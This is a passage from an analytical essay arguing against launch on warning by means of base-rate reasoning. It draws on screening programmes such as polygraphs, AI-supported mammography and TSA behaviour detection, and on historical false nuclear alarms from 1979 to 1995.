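2. Most alarms are therefore false, even if the system almost never misses an attack.
3. Launching on a false alarm is at least as bad as holding fire during a real attack.
4. In the few minutes available, leaders cannot get evidence strong enough to reverse the odds.
5. Leaders should therefore not launch on warning.

If attacks are rare enough, arithmetic implies that most alarms will be false. The comparison of harms holds best for countries whose weapons would survive a first strike. Most of the remaining dispute is about how rare attacks are and how much a leader can learn before the missiles land.

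### The rate of something that has never happened

One objection is that nobody can measure the base rate of an event that has never happened. Data on ordinary wars are of limited help in estimating it. Standley and colleagues note that the power law that researchers often use to describe the severity of wars cannot supply a prior probability, because its average is infinite.

However, the argument depends only on attacks being much rarer than false alarms, not on an exact rate, and history offers some evidence that they are. By 2026, 69 years had passed since the Soviet Union acquired a missile that could reach the continental United States. If the chance of an attack had been more than about 4.3% in each of those years, the chance of having no attack in all 69 would have been less than 5%. Even at 4.3% a year, with one serious false alarm a year, only about one alarm in 25 would be real.

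A single estimate requires an assumption about which probabilities were plausible beforehand. For outcomes that have never occurred, such as a leader launching on a false alarm, Barrett and colleagues use a standard method that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at first and then updates on the record. After n opportunities without the event, the expected probability next time is 1 / (n + 2). For 69 years without a nuclear attack, that gives 1.4% a year. This is probably too high, since few people would initially consider a 90% yearly chance of nuclear attack as plausible as a 1% chance. The estimate also assumes that the probability is the same every year.

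Another approach is to survey experts and forecasters. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The paper also lists earlier surveys, including one from 2005 commissioned by Senator Richard Lugar. Its respondents gave a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, but 79% of them expected terrorists to be responsible, and a terrorist bomb might not be delivered by missile.

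Other estimates come from forecasting groups and models. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) combined the risks from crises, accidents and conventional wars, and found an expected probability of nuclear war above 50% over the previous 66 years, or just over 1% a year if spread evenly. The table shows what each estimate would imply for a system with a 99% hit rate and one serious false alarm a year.

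| Source | Event | Chance per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 2.2% | 1 in 47 |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war in the past 66 years | Just over 1% | About 1 in 100 |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (90% range 0.02% to 7%) | 1 in 110 (1 in 5,000 to 1 in 15) |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 1 in 290 |
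| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 1 in 400 |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |

Each of these events differs somewhat from a missile attack on the country that owns the warning system. Respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues thought the risk was spread fairly evenly over five conflicts, including India against Pakistan and Israel against Iran, so an American system should use a lower figure. But a limited attack might kill fewer than 10 million people, which is a reason to use a higher one. The estimates are best read as a range, and even at the highest estimate, 14 of every 15 alarms would be false.

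The estimate from Barrett and colleagues concerns launches that happen by mistake. These count toward the base rate because a mistaken Russian launch would be a real attack on the United States, which the American system should detect. One country's false alarms therefore add to the other's base rate. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median estimate falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Barrett and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers, because some inputs are probably too high and the model leaves out many ways a system could fail.

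*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* discusses how to treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. For a single decision, a leader who cannot choose between two estimates should average them, and the higher one will largely determine the result. If 2% and 0.02% a year seem equally credible, the average is about 1%, which is half the high estimate but 50 times the low one. In the model of mistaken launches, the mean is 2% a year, although the median is 0.9%. Someone who thinks the base rate can't be known should therefore take alarms somewhat more seriously than the typical expert would, but not nearly enough to reverse the conclusion in calm times.

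### The average year and the present week

A better objection, and a correct one, is that a leader should use the probability of attack now, not the average since the 1950s. But it is hard to decide which past situations resemble the present one, a difficulty statisticians call the reference-class problem. In Bar-Hillel's simple version, if you know what share of cabs are blue in the part of town where the accident happened, you should use that share instead of the city-wide figure. But if the local figure is only an estimate, you cannot discard the city-wide one.

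For nuclear attack, the narrower classes contain very few cases. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely rate of serious US-Russian crises at one in 50 years, counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the highest rate at three in 50 years. Applying the 1 / (n + 2) rule to crises instead of years gives a one-in-three chance of attack per crisis if there has been one crisis, and one in five if there have been three. Those figures mostly reflect the lack of data. But the broader class, all years since 1957, mixes the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War with hundreds of uneventful months.

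Both worked examples can be true of the same world. Suppose there is one three-week crisis every 50 years, with a 1% chance of attack each week. Crises then contribute about 0.06% a year to the risk. If the total risk is one attack per 1,000 years, or 0.1% a year, quiet periods contribute the remaining 0.04%. An alarm would be real about one time in 2,500 on a quiet day and about one time in three during a crisis, so the average of one in 1,000 fits neither case. Using the current probability of attack instead of the average therefore strengthens the argument against launching on most days but weakens it in a crisis, when a launch is most likely.

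Leaders would still have to know how high the current risk is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes three military conflicts in 2025 under the shadow of nuclear weapons. Those conflicts are a reason to think the current risk is above average, but the clock setting is not a probability that leaders could put into the formula.

Researchers who have asked people to estimate probabilities in a crisis have received very different answers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on workshops in which 39 participants estimated how crises with China, Russia or North Korea might escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of a nuclear strike on a US state ranged from about 9% to a figure twenty orders of magnitude smaller. The Carnegie Endowment notes that differences between extremely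 small estimates may mean little, and most of its other comparisons leave out the extremes. Even so, estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude, and participants' areas of expertise did not explain the differences.

A much smaller disagreement than that would be enough to change a decision. If there is one serious false alarm a year and the chance of attack is 0.01% per week, an alarm has about a 0.5% chance of being real. That rises to 34% if the chance of attack is 1% per week, and to 84% if it is 10%. Two advisers who agree completely about the sensors could therefore give a president opposite advice because they disagree about how likely an attack was before the alarm.

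The expert survey offers a rough check on the figure of 1% a week. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, which would add about five percentage points. Five weeks of war at 1% a week would add the same amount. Experts who gave such answers either expected the most dangerous period to be short or thought 1% a week was too high for most of it.

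Officers also risk counting a crisis twice. Tension is a good reason to raise the prior probability of attack. But if officers also accept weaker sensor evidence because of it, the alarm that reaches the president is worth less than one that met the peacetime standard would be, given the same prior. In the example, this lowers the 34% to 5%.

### When the evidence is strong enough

The last objection is that strong evidence can overcome even a tiny prior, which is true in principle. If an alarm starts with odds of about one in 1,000 of being real, further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 brings them to about even. Reaching 99% certainty from the same starting odds takes a ratio of about 100,000. In the crisis where 34% of alarms are real, a ratio of about 190 is enough for 99% certainty.

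A second sensor could supply some of this. Suppose a radar confirms nearly every real attack but wrongly confirms only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. Its confirmation would bring the odds in calm times to about even. This works only if the formula uses the false-alarm rate from before the radar check. If the one serious false alarm a year has already passed that check, the odds already include the radar's evidence, and a briefer who cites it again is counting it twice.

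The content of the alarm matters too. A real first strike would probably involve many missiles. That reasoning helped the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decide that a satellite warning of an American attack was false, in a 1983 incident that Chatham House describes. It is less safe to conclude that an alarm showing many missiles is real, because a fault that can make one missile appear may be able to make hundreds appear just as easily.

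The number and location of nuclear explosions would soon show whether a large attack was under way, but launch on warning requires a decision before then. The base-rate argument is strongest against launching on a single source in calm times. It is weaker in a severe crisis when independent sensors agree, provided that their agreement does not come from a shared error and the standards for sounding the alarm have not loosened.

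## Evidence from screening programmes

Nobody can check these calculations against real nuclear attacks. But many organisations screen large numbers of people or events for something rare, and some have measured their results.

### Lie detectors and spies

Concerned about security violations at its national laboratories, the US Department of Energy asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the polygraph, or lie detector. It records physical responses such as breathing and blood flow while an examiner asks questions. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the Council concluded that the results are too inaccurate for screening staff, although polygraphs do much better than chance when investigators ask about a specific crime.

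The National Research Council compared two imaginary groups of 10,000 people who take the same test. The test has an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, and its threshold is set to catch 80% of the guilty.

| | Employees | Criminal suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people in the group | 10 | 5,000 |
| Guilty people flagged | 8 | 4,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1,600 | About 800 |
| Share of flagged people who are guilty | 0.5% | 83% |

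Among the employees, the test flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches. In the same model, a stricter threshold would flag only about 40 innocent employees, but it would catch only two of the ten spies, and 95% of the people flagged would still be innocent. The Council thought even these figures were too optimistic, because real polygraph screening is very unlikely to be as accurate as the model assumes.

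The Council concluded that the base rate affects the number of innocent people flagged per guilty person caught far more than accuracy or the threshold does. That number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is. Raising accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, from 0.70 to 0.90 reduces it by a factor of six to seven if the threshold is set to catch half the guilty.

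That conclusion holds only for the range of accuracy that lie detectors might plausibly reach. If its threshold were set to catch half the spies, a test with d' = 4, as in the earlier example of attack warning, would flag only about one innocent employee for every 16 spies it caught. Good enough sensors can therefore overcome a base rate of one in 1,000, but at one in a million the same test would raise about 63 false alarms for every attack it caught.

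The base rate for spies is also easier to estimate than the one for nuclear attack. The National Academies' *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening* suggests starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, adding an estimate of undetected spies, and dividing by the number of people with access to secrets. It also explains that a false positive usually does the government little harm when it leads to rejecting a job applicant, but may sideline an experienced employee whose skills are hard to replace.

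Polygraph programmes may still have benefits that do not depend on the test's accuracy. People who believe the test works may confess or decide not to spy. The Council noted that a programme could keep some of this deterrent effect even if it almost never judged anyone deceptive. A warning system might similarly discourage a surprise attack just by existing, but that would not make any particular alarm more believable. The Council also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

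### Breast screening before modern AI

Breast screening has much better evidence because doctors eventually learn who had cancer. It also has a long history of software that performed well in the laboratory and badly in clinics.

US regulators approved computer-aided detection for breast X-rays in 1998. The software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides whether any need further investigation. In early studies, it often marked the cancers on selected images. Use grew quickly after Medicare, a public insurance programme, raised its payments for the technology in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening X-rays in the Medicare population.

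In the first large comparison in ordinary practice, the share of healthy women wrongly flagged rose from 9.8% to 12.8% at seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 X-rays hardly changed.

Those facilities were using film and an early version of the software that their radiologists were still getting used to. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) therefore examined 625,625 digital X-rays that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without the software. They detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and the false-alarm rate per X-ray was about 8.5% in both cases. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the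 software did not change the results.

Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the hit rate was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup in a study that did not assign the software at random. One possible reason for the lower rate is that radiologists more easily overlook a cancer the software has failed to mark.

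The base rate helps explain why the laboratory results did not carry over. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic view, the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To benefit from that one correct mark, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones. US missile-warning crews face a similar burden, with 1,200 false alarms per real event. A laboratory test that uses mostly images with cancer does not show whether people can find the rare correct mark among thousands of false ones.

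### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

The strongest evidence that newer AI can improve a screening programme comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their X-rays read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total.

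Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe several features meant to prevent the problems of the older software. The AI marked suspicious areas only in the riskiest 30% or so of examinations, and radiologists first looked at each image without the marks. The AI's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. These included more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy, some marked on earlier X-rays where radiologists had missed them.

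The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). A recall is a doctor's request that a woman return for more tests, so recalling a woman who doesn't have cancer is a false alarm.

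| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the programme found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. Since the hit rate rose and the false-alarm rate did not, the improvement came from greater accuracy, not just a lower threshold.

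A programme could instead use greater accuracy to reduce false alarms, but MASAI did not test that. The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a study in which false positives fell by 32% and detection rose by 17%. The study did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

The hit rates depend on counting missed cancers, which are usually found when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse by this measure.

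Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the position paper interprets as a sign of real benefit. This is only moderate evidence, because an invasive cancer can grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on both is unknown.

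The trial also took place under favourable conditions. Sixteen radiologists at a single centre read all the images, which came from one manufacturer's machines, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The trial compared complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from using the software to decide which images needed a second reader.

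Local practice appears to affect false alarms much more than either generation of software did. The American radiologists wrongly flagged about 8.5% of X-rays and the Swedish radiologists about 1.5%, with or without software. Differences in the women screened and in the follow-up period may explain some of this gap, but the two countries also differ in how readily they recall women.

### Looking for terrorists at airports

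In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects American airports, began testing a programme called SPOT to identify dangerous passengers by their behaviour. By 2012, about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports. They watched passengers in the queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points had to go through a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if a passenger's behaviour became more suspicious or if they found something like a forged document.

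The design resembles that of a good screening programme, with a quick first test and a fairly cheap second one. But *Aviation Security* (2013), by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no adequate evidence that the first test worked. It drew on four reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people who judged deception from behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If that means they flagged 54% of liars and 46% of honest people, being flagged multiplies the odds that someone is lying by about 1.2. By comparison, a recall in the AI group of the Swedish trial multiplied the odds of cancer by about 54.

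The TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT since 2007. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) had already criticised the agency for introducing SPOT nationwide before establishing whether it had a scientific basis. A government study published in 2011 then compared 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT with 71,589 chosen at random, and found that SPOT was better than random selection at identifying "high-risk" passengers.

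GAO considered the study inconclusive. Officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, which may have affected how they treated them, and airports collected the data unevenly over the year. The study also recorded no terrorists. It counted passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if police arrested them. Finding such people may be useful, but a drug smuggler's nervousness is weak evidence of how a terrorist would behave.

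The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises GAO's figures for the programme's early years. Between May 2004 and August 2008, officers selected 152,000 travellers for further inspection and referred 14,000 of them to the police, who made about 1,100 arrests. The TSA found no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases. If none of the 152,000 was a terrorist, probably fewer than one in 50,000 of the programme's alarms was real.

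That record alone doesn't prove that SPOT would miss terrorists, since there may have been hardly any to find. However, GAO also found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through airports with SPOT at least 23 times. According to the Cato Institute, the programme caught none of them. If each trip had been a fair and independent test, a programme with a hit rate above about 12% would have been unlikely to miss them every time. But some of them may have had no immediate plan to attack, and so less reason to look nervous.

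Poor records made it harder for programme staff to learn from incidents. GAO describes a passenger who tried to board aircraft with a handgun at two airports within two weeks. Screeners found the gun both times, but the passenger gave a plausible explanation. Analysts noticed the pattern because both incidents were in a shared database that many SPOT airports still could not access. The TSA later expanded access and shortened its list of suspicious behaviours, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the remaining 36.

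In a separate review, GAO found that the TSA did have data on the effectiveness of baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs. This is probably because a tester can hide a fake bomb in a suitcase but can't realistically imitate a terrorist's state of mind.

### Computer intrusions and data mining

Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a system that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from attacks. Even if software catches all 20, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 records would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only 2% of alarms would be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000.

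Security teams can tolerate a higher rate of false alarms than strategic warning can, because they can check most alarms against other logs, and blocking a harmless connection for an hour usually does little damage. They also face real attacks often enough to learn from them. Their main difficulty is the attention that false alarms take up.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies also hoped to find terrorists by searching databases of travel, purchases and communications for suspicious patterns. Banks already used similar methods to detect credit-card fraud, but they have large numbers of confirmed frauds to learn from and can check an alarm by calling the customer. Terrorists are far rarer, their plots differ from one another, and investigating an innocent person is more expensive and intrusive than a phone call.

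A 2008 National Research Council report concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was not feasible. According to GAO, the report also found no scientific support for linking behaviour or bodily signs to mental states as complex as terrorist intent. AI has improved greatly since 2008, which weakens any objection based on the limits of the software, but this progress has not increased the number of confirmed terrorists whose records could train or test a system.

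### How strategic warning compares

The breast-screening programme and SPOT both looked for something uncommon but were very different in most other respects. Strategic warning has something in common with each.

| | Breast screening | SPOT | Nuclear attack warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 1 in 140 women | Unknown, extremely low | Unknown, extremely low |
| Confirmed real cases | Hundreds in one trial | None | None |
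| Second test | More images, then a biopsy | Search and conversation | Other sensors |
| Time for the second test | Days or weeks | About 13 minutes | Minutes |
| Harm from a false alarm | Anxiety, sometimes a biopsy | Delay and a search | From a short conference to nuclear war |
| Opponent who adapts | No | Yes | Yes |

A false alarm in breast screening is tolerable largely because a fairly safe second test can correct it. About 70% of the recalls in the AI group were false alarms, but doctors followed up the X-ray with more images and, where necessary, a tissue sample before deciding whether to treat a woman for cancer.

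At a much lower base rate of one cancer per million women, the same X-ray reading would produce about 19,000 false alarms for each real one. Four independent tests of the same quality would all have to be positive before cancer became more likely than not. Missile sensors may be far more accurate, but the calculation shows why a single confirmation, which is enough for breast cancer, may not be enough for a nuclear attack.

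The second test in strategic warning is better than most in that radar provides new evidence about a launch reported by satellite, whereas a second radiologist looks at the same image as the first. But waiting for the radar uses up much of the missile's flight time, and only a warhead's explosion can confirm an attack the way a biopsy confirms cancer.

The Swedish researchers could count both false alarms and misses because they compared their results with medical records and a cancer registry. The TSA did not know which of its cleared passengers were dangerous. Missile warning crews get partial feedback. They soon learn whether a track was a real missile, but they have never had a nuclear attack to learn from.

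Radiologists also see what they are looking for more often than warning officers do. Most of the radiologists in the Swedish trial read at least 5,000 examinations a year, which would include about 36 women with cancer. A warning officer may see thousands of false tracks and many real missiles in a career without ever seeing an attack. That experience is good training for recognising missiles and dismissing familiar faults, but not for deciding what to do about an alarm that looks real.

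The MASAI trial included 105,934 women, of whom about 775 had cancer, including cases that screening missed. If one in a million potential missile events were an attack, a trial of warning software would take about 10,000 years to include as many real attacks, at the 78,000 events a year that the US Space Force tracks.

A trial limited to telling missiles from false tracks would be practical and could measure how well crews perform with and without the software. The history of computer-aided detection strongly supports testing the crew and software together.

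Such a trial would still depend on substitutes for the real event, as the study of SPOT did. A test missile is a much better substitute for an attacking missile than a drug smuggler is for a terrorist, because its engine produces the same kind of heat. But a real attack might involve hundreds of missiles and damage to the sensors, so the hit rate in war may be lower than the hit rate for single launches in peacetime.

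Even with AI, the Swedish programme missed about one cancer in five, though this was still an improvement on screening without it. Health officials can judge a programme by its average result because each error affects one patient and her family. In strategic warning, a single mistaken launch could outweigh decades of correct decisions. Warning errors may also be connected, since one faulty component can trigger a series of alarms, while a misread X-ray doesn't affect the next woman's result.

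This difference matters least at the first look, where a false track that an operator can dismiss in a minute does less harm than a recall in breast cancer screening.

Unlike a tumour, an enemy can study the system used to detect it, just as spies can learn ways to pass a polygraph. Measurements from ordinary operations may therefore overstate how well a warning system would perform against an enemy trying to defeat it.

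### What warning agencies can borrow

The Swedish approach to AI in screening, in which software decided how much human attention each image received but a radiologist still looked at every one, would suit the filtering of missile tracks. The Space Force's 78,000 potential events a year amount to about nine an hour, so a person should be able to look briefly at each track while software picks out those that need a second opinion, without hiding any from the crew.

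SPOT and computer-aided detection also show the danger of introducing a tool widely before testing it in practice. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of computer-aided detection at more than $400 million a year, with little evidence of benefit. GAO was still asking for evidence on behaviour detection ten years after the TSA started the national programme. Warning agencies have another reason to test first, because the event a tool is supposed to detect could take decades to occur.

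The screening evidence is least encouraging for the slower task of judging whether an adversary is preparing an attack. Like SPOT, that task involves inferring intentions from indirect signs when there are almost no confirmed cases and opponents may be hiding their intentions. Sánchez's review found a similar divide in medicine. AI helped doctors in trials of well-defined detection tasks, such as finding cancers on X-rays. In the only randomised trial it found of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

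GPT-4 is far behind current models, and it scored 92% in that trial when it worked alone, so we can learn more from the result about how doctors used the model than about what AI can do. The researchers could calculate those scores only because they knew the correct diagnoses, whereas intelligence agencies rarely know what a foreign leader intended. However, agencies can often check a doubtful alarm by collecting more information.

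## False warnings of nuclear attack and their causes

Nobody can run a trial like MASAI on strategic warning, but there are records of its false alarms, and the American ones are the best documented. The Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States from 1977 to 1984. Taken literally, that total would mean that American crews saw about seven false attacks a day for eight years. More than 5% of the indications were serious enough to need a second look, according to the summary in *Let's go No-LOW*.

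They saw nothing like that. Marsh reproduces NORAD's yearly figures for each level of conference up to 1983. These add up to the following totals.

| Conference | Reason for calling it | Number, 1977–1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | Harmless heat sources or launches, or a change to a sensor | 17,796 |
| Missile display for a possible threat | A detection that might threaten North America | 999 |
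| Threat assessment | NORAD's commander saw a possible threat | 6 |
| Missile attack | The threat persisted, so the President had to join | 0 |

Another year of routine conferences at the early 1980s pace would bring the first row to about 20,784, the Center's total. That total is therefore probably just the number of routine conferences, and the Center's "more than 5 percent" is probably the second row, which equals 5.6% of the first.

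Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that staff called routine conferences for events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches, and also when they had repositioned a sensor and expected odd readings. Very few of the 20,784 routine conferences were warnings of an attack, so calling them all false alarms is misleading.

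Every routine conference in 1979 and the first half of 1980 began with a real physical signal or a change to a sensor. The same total therefore also leaves out some of the most worrying faults, in which computers or communications equipment sent out false information on their own. NORAD told the senators that such faults happened perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of them before June 1980.

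Six threat assessment conferences in seven years is close to the rate of one serious false alarm a year in the earlier worked examples, but all six took place from 1978 to 1980, at two a year. Sources disagree slightly on the count. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) includes an extra conference on 6 June 1980, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, states that the alarm stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference.

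### November 1979: a simulated attack

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at its alternate in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference while staff checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles.

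On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The display was convincing because it came from software designed to simulate a Soviet attack. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very likely a false alarm.

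Even so, at least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, without the President on board. Crews in the underground control centres for land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. Accounts differ on the bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, mentions only the fighters and the command aircraft in its account of that day.

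NORAD was testing the simulation software on its warning computers, and the data somehow passed into the live display. The usual explanation for the false warning is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General Hartinger, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

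Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a separate test facility, and GAO put the cost at $16 million. *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) records two more cases, before the facility opened, in which test data was taken for real. On 5 March 1980, software at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

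### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other command posts by sending them a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The first sign came on 28 May, when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At about the same time, the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

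The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a specialist website, has put together a timeline from declassified documents, which disagree on some details.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
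| 4 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer opens a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
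| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

The officers had reason to doubt the warning because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the reported number of missiles changed without any pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had all supposedly landed already. NORAD's own screen stayed normal because its data arrived by another route, which also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

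On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. A software change made after the first alarm did not prevent the second. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and called the situation "very serious".

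Investigators blamed NORAD's false warnings of June 1980 on a computer chip that cost 46 cents. The chip was probably the cause, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces also points out that random twos in the missile count do not explain a display of 9,000 missiles.

SAC reacted so fast because its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. A Department of Defense memo shows that Brown defended this practice to Carter by arguing that bombers on the ground have very little time to escape. Signal detection theory supports a low threshold for reversible steps such as this. After June, the Air Force told the duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

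The best-known story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote that a 3 a.m. phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the President when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but that day's alarm came later in the morning. The hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better.

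### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missiles rising from American missile fields. Soviet satellites were aimed at the edge of the Earth so a missile would stand out against the blackness of space. Forden explains that this angle normally reduced the risk of mistaking reflections from clouds or snow for a launch. That night, the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds.

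Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, but the system showed only five missiles. He later said he had refused to pass on the alert because nobody starts a war with five missiles. Forden suggests that the Soviet command may also have held back because it distrusted the system, which had been in operation only since the previous year.

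Forden reports no movement of Soviet forces. He estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes, but he gives the same estimate for all four of these cases, and the alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted far longer. The Soviet Union apparently responded by placing satellites in a second type of orbit, so that at least one would always have a view free of glare.

In the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, displays showed missiles that the sensors had not detected. In the Soviet alarm of September 1983, the sensor itself reported launches that had not happened, and the main reason to doubt it was Petrov's idea of what a real attack would look like.

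### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, off the coast of Norway, to study the northern lights. It was the largest research rocket ever launched from there, and it climbed to about 930 miles on a path away from Russia. To Russian radar crews, it looked like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars.

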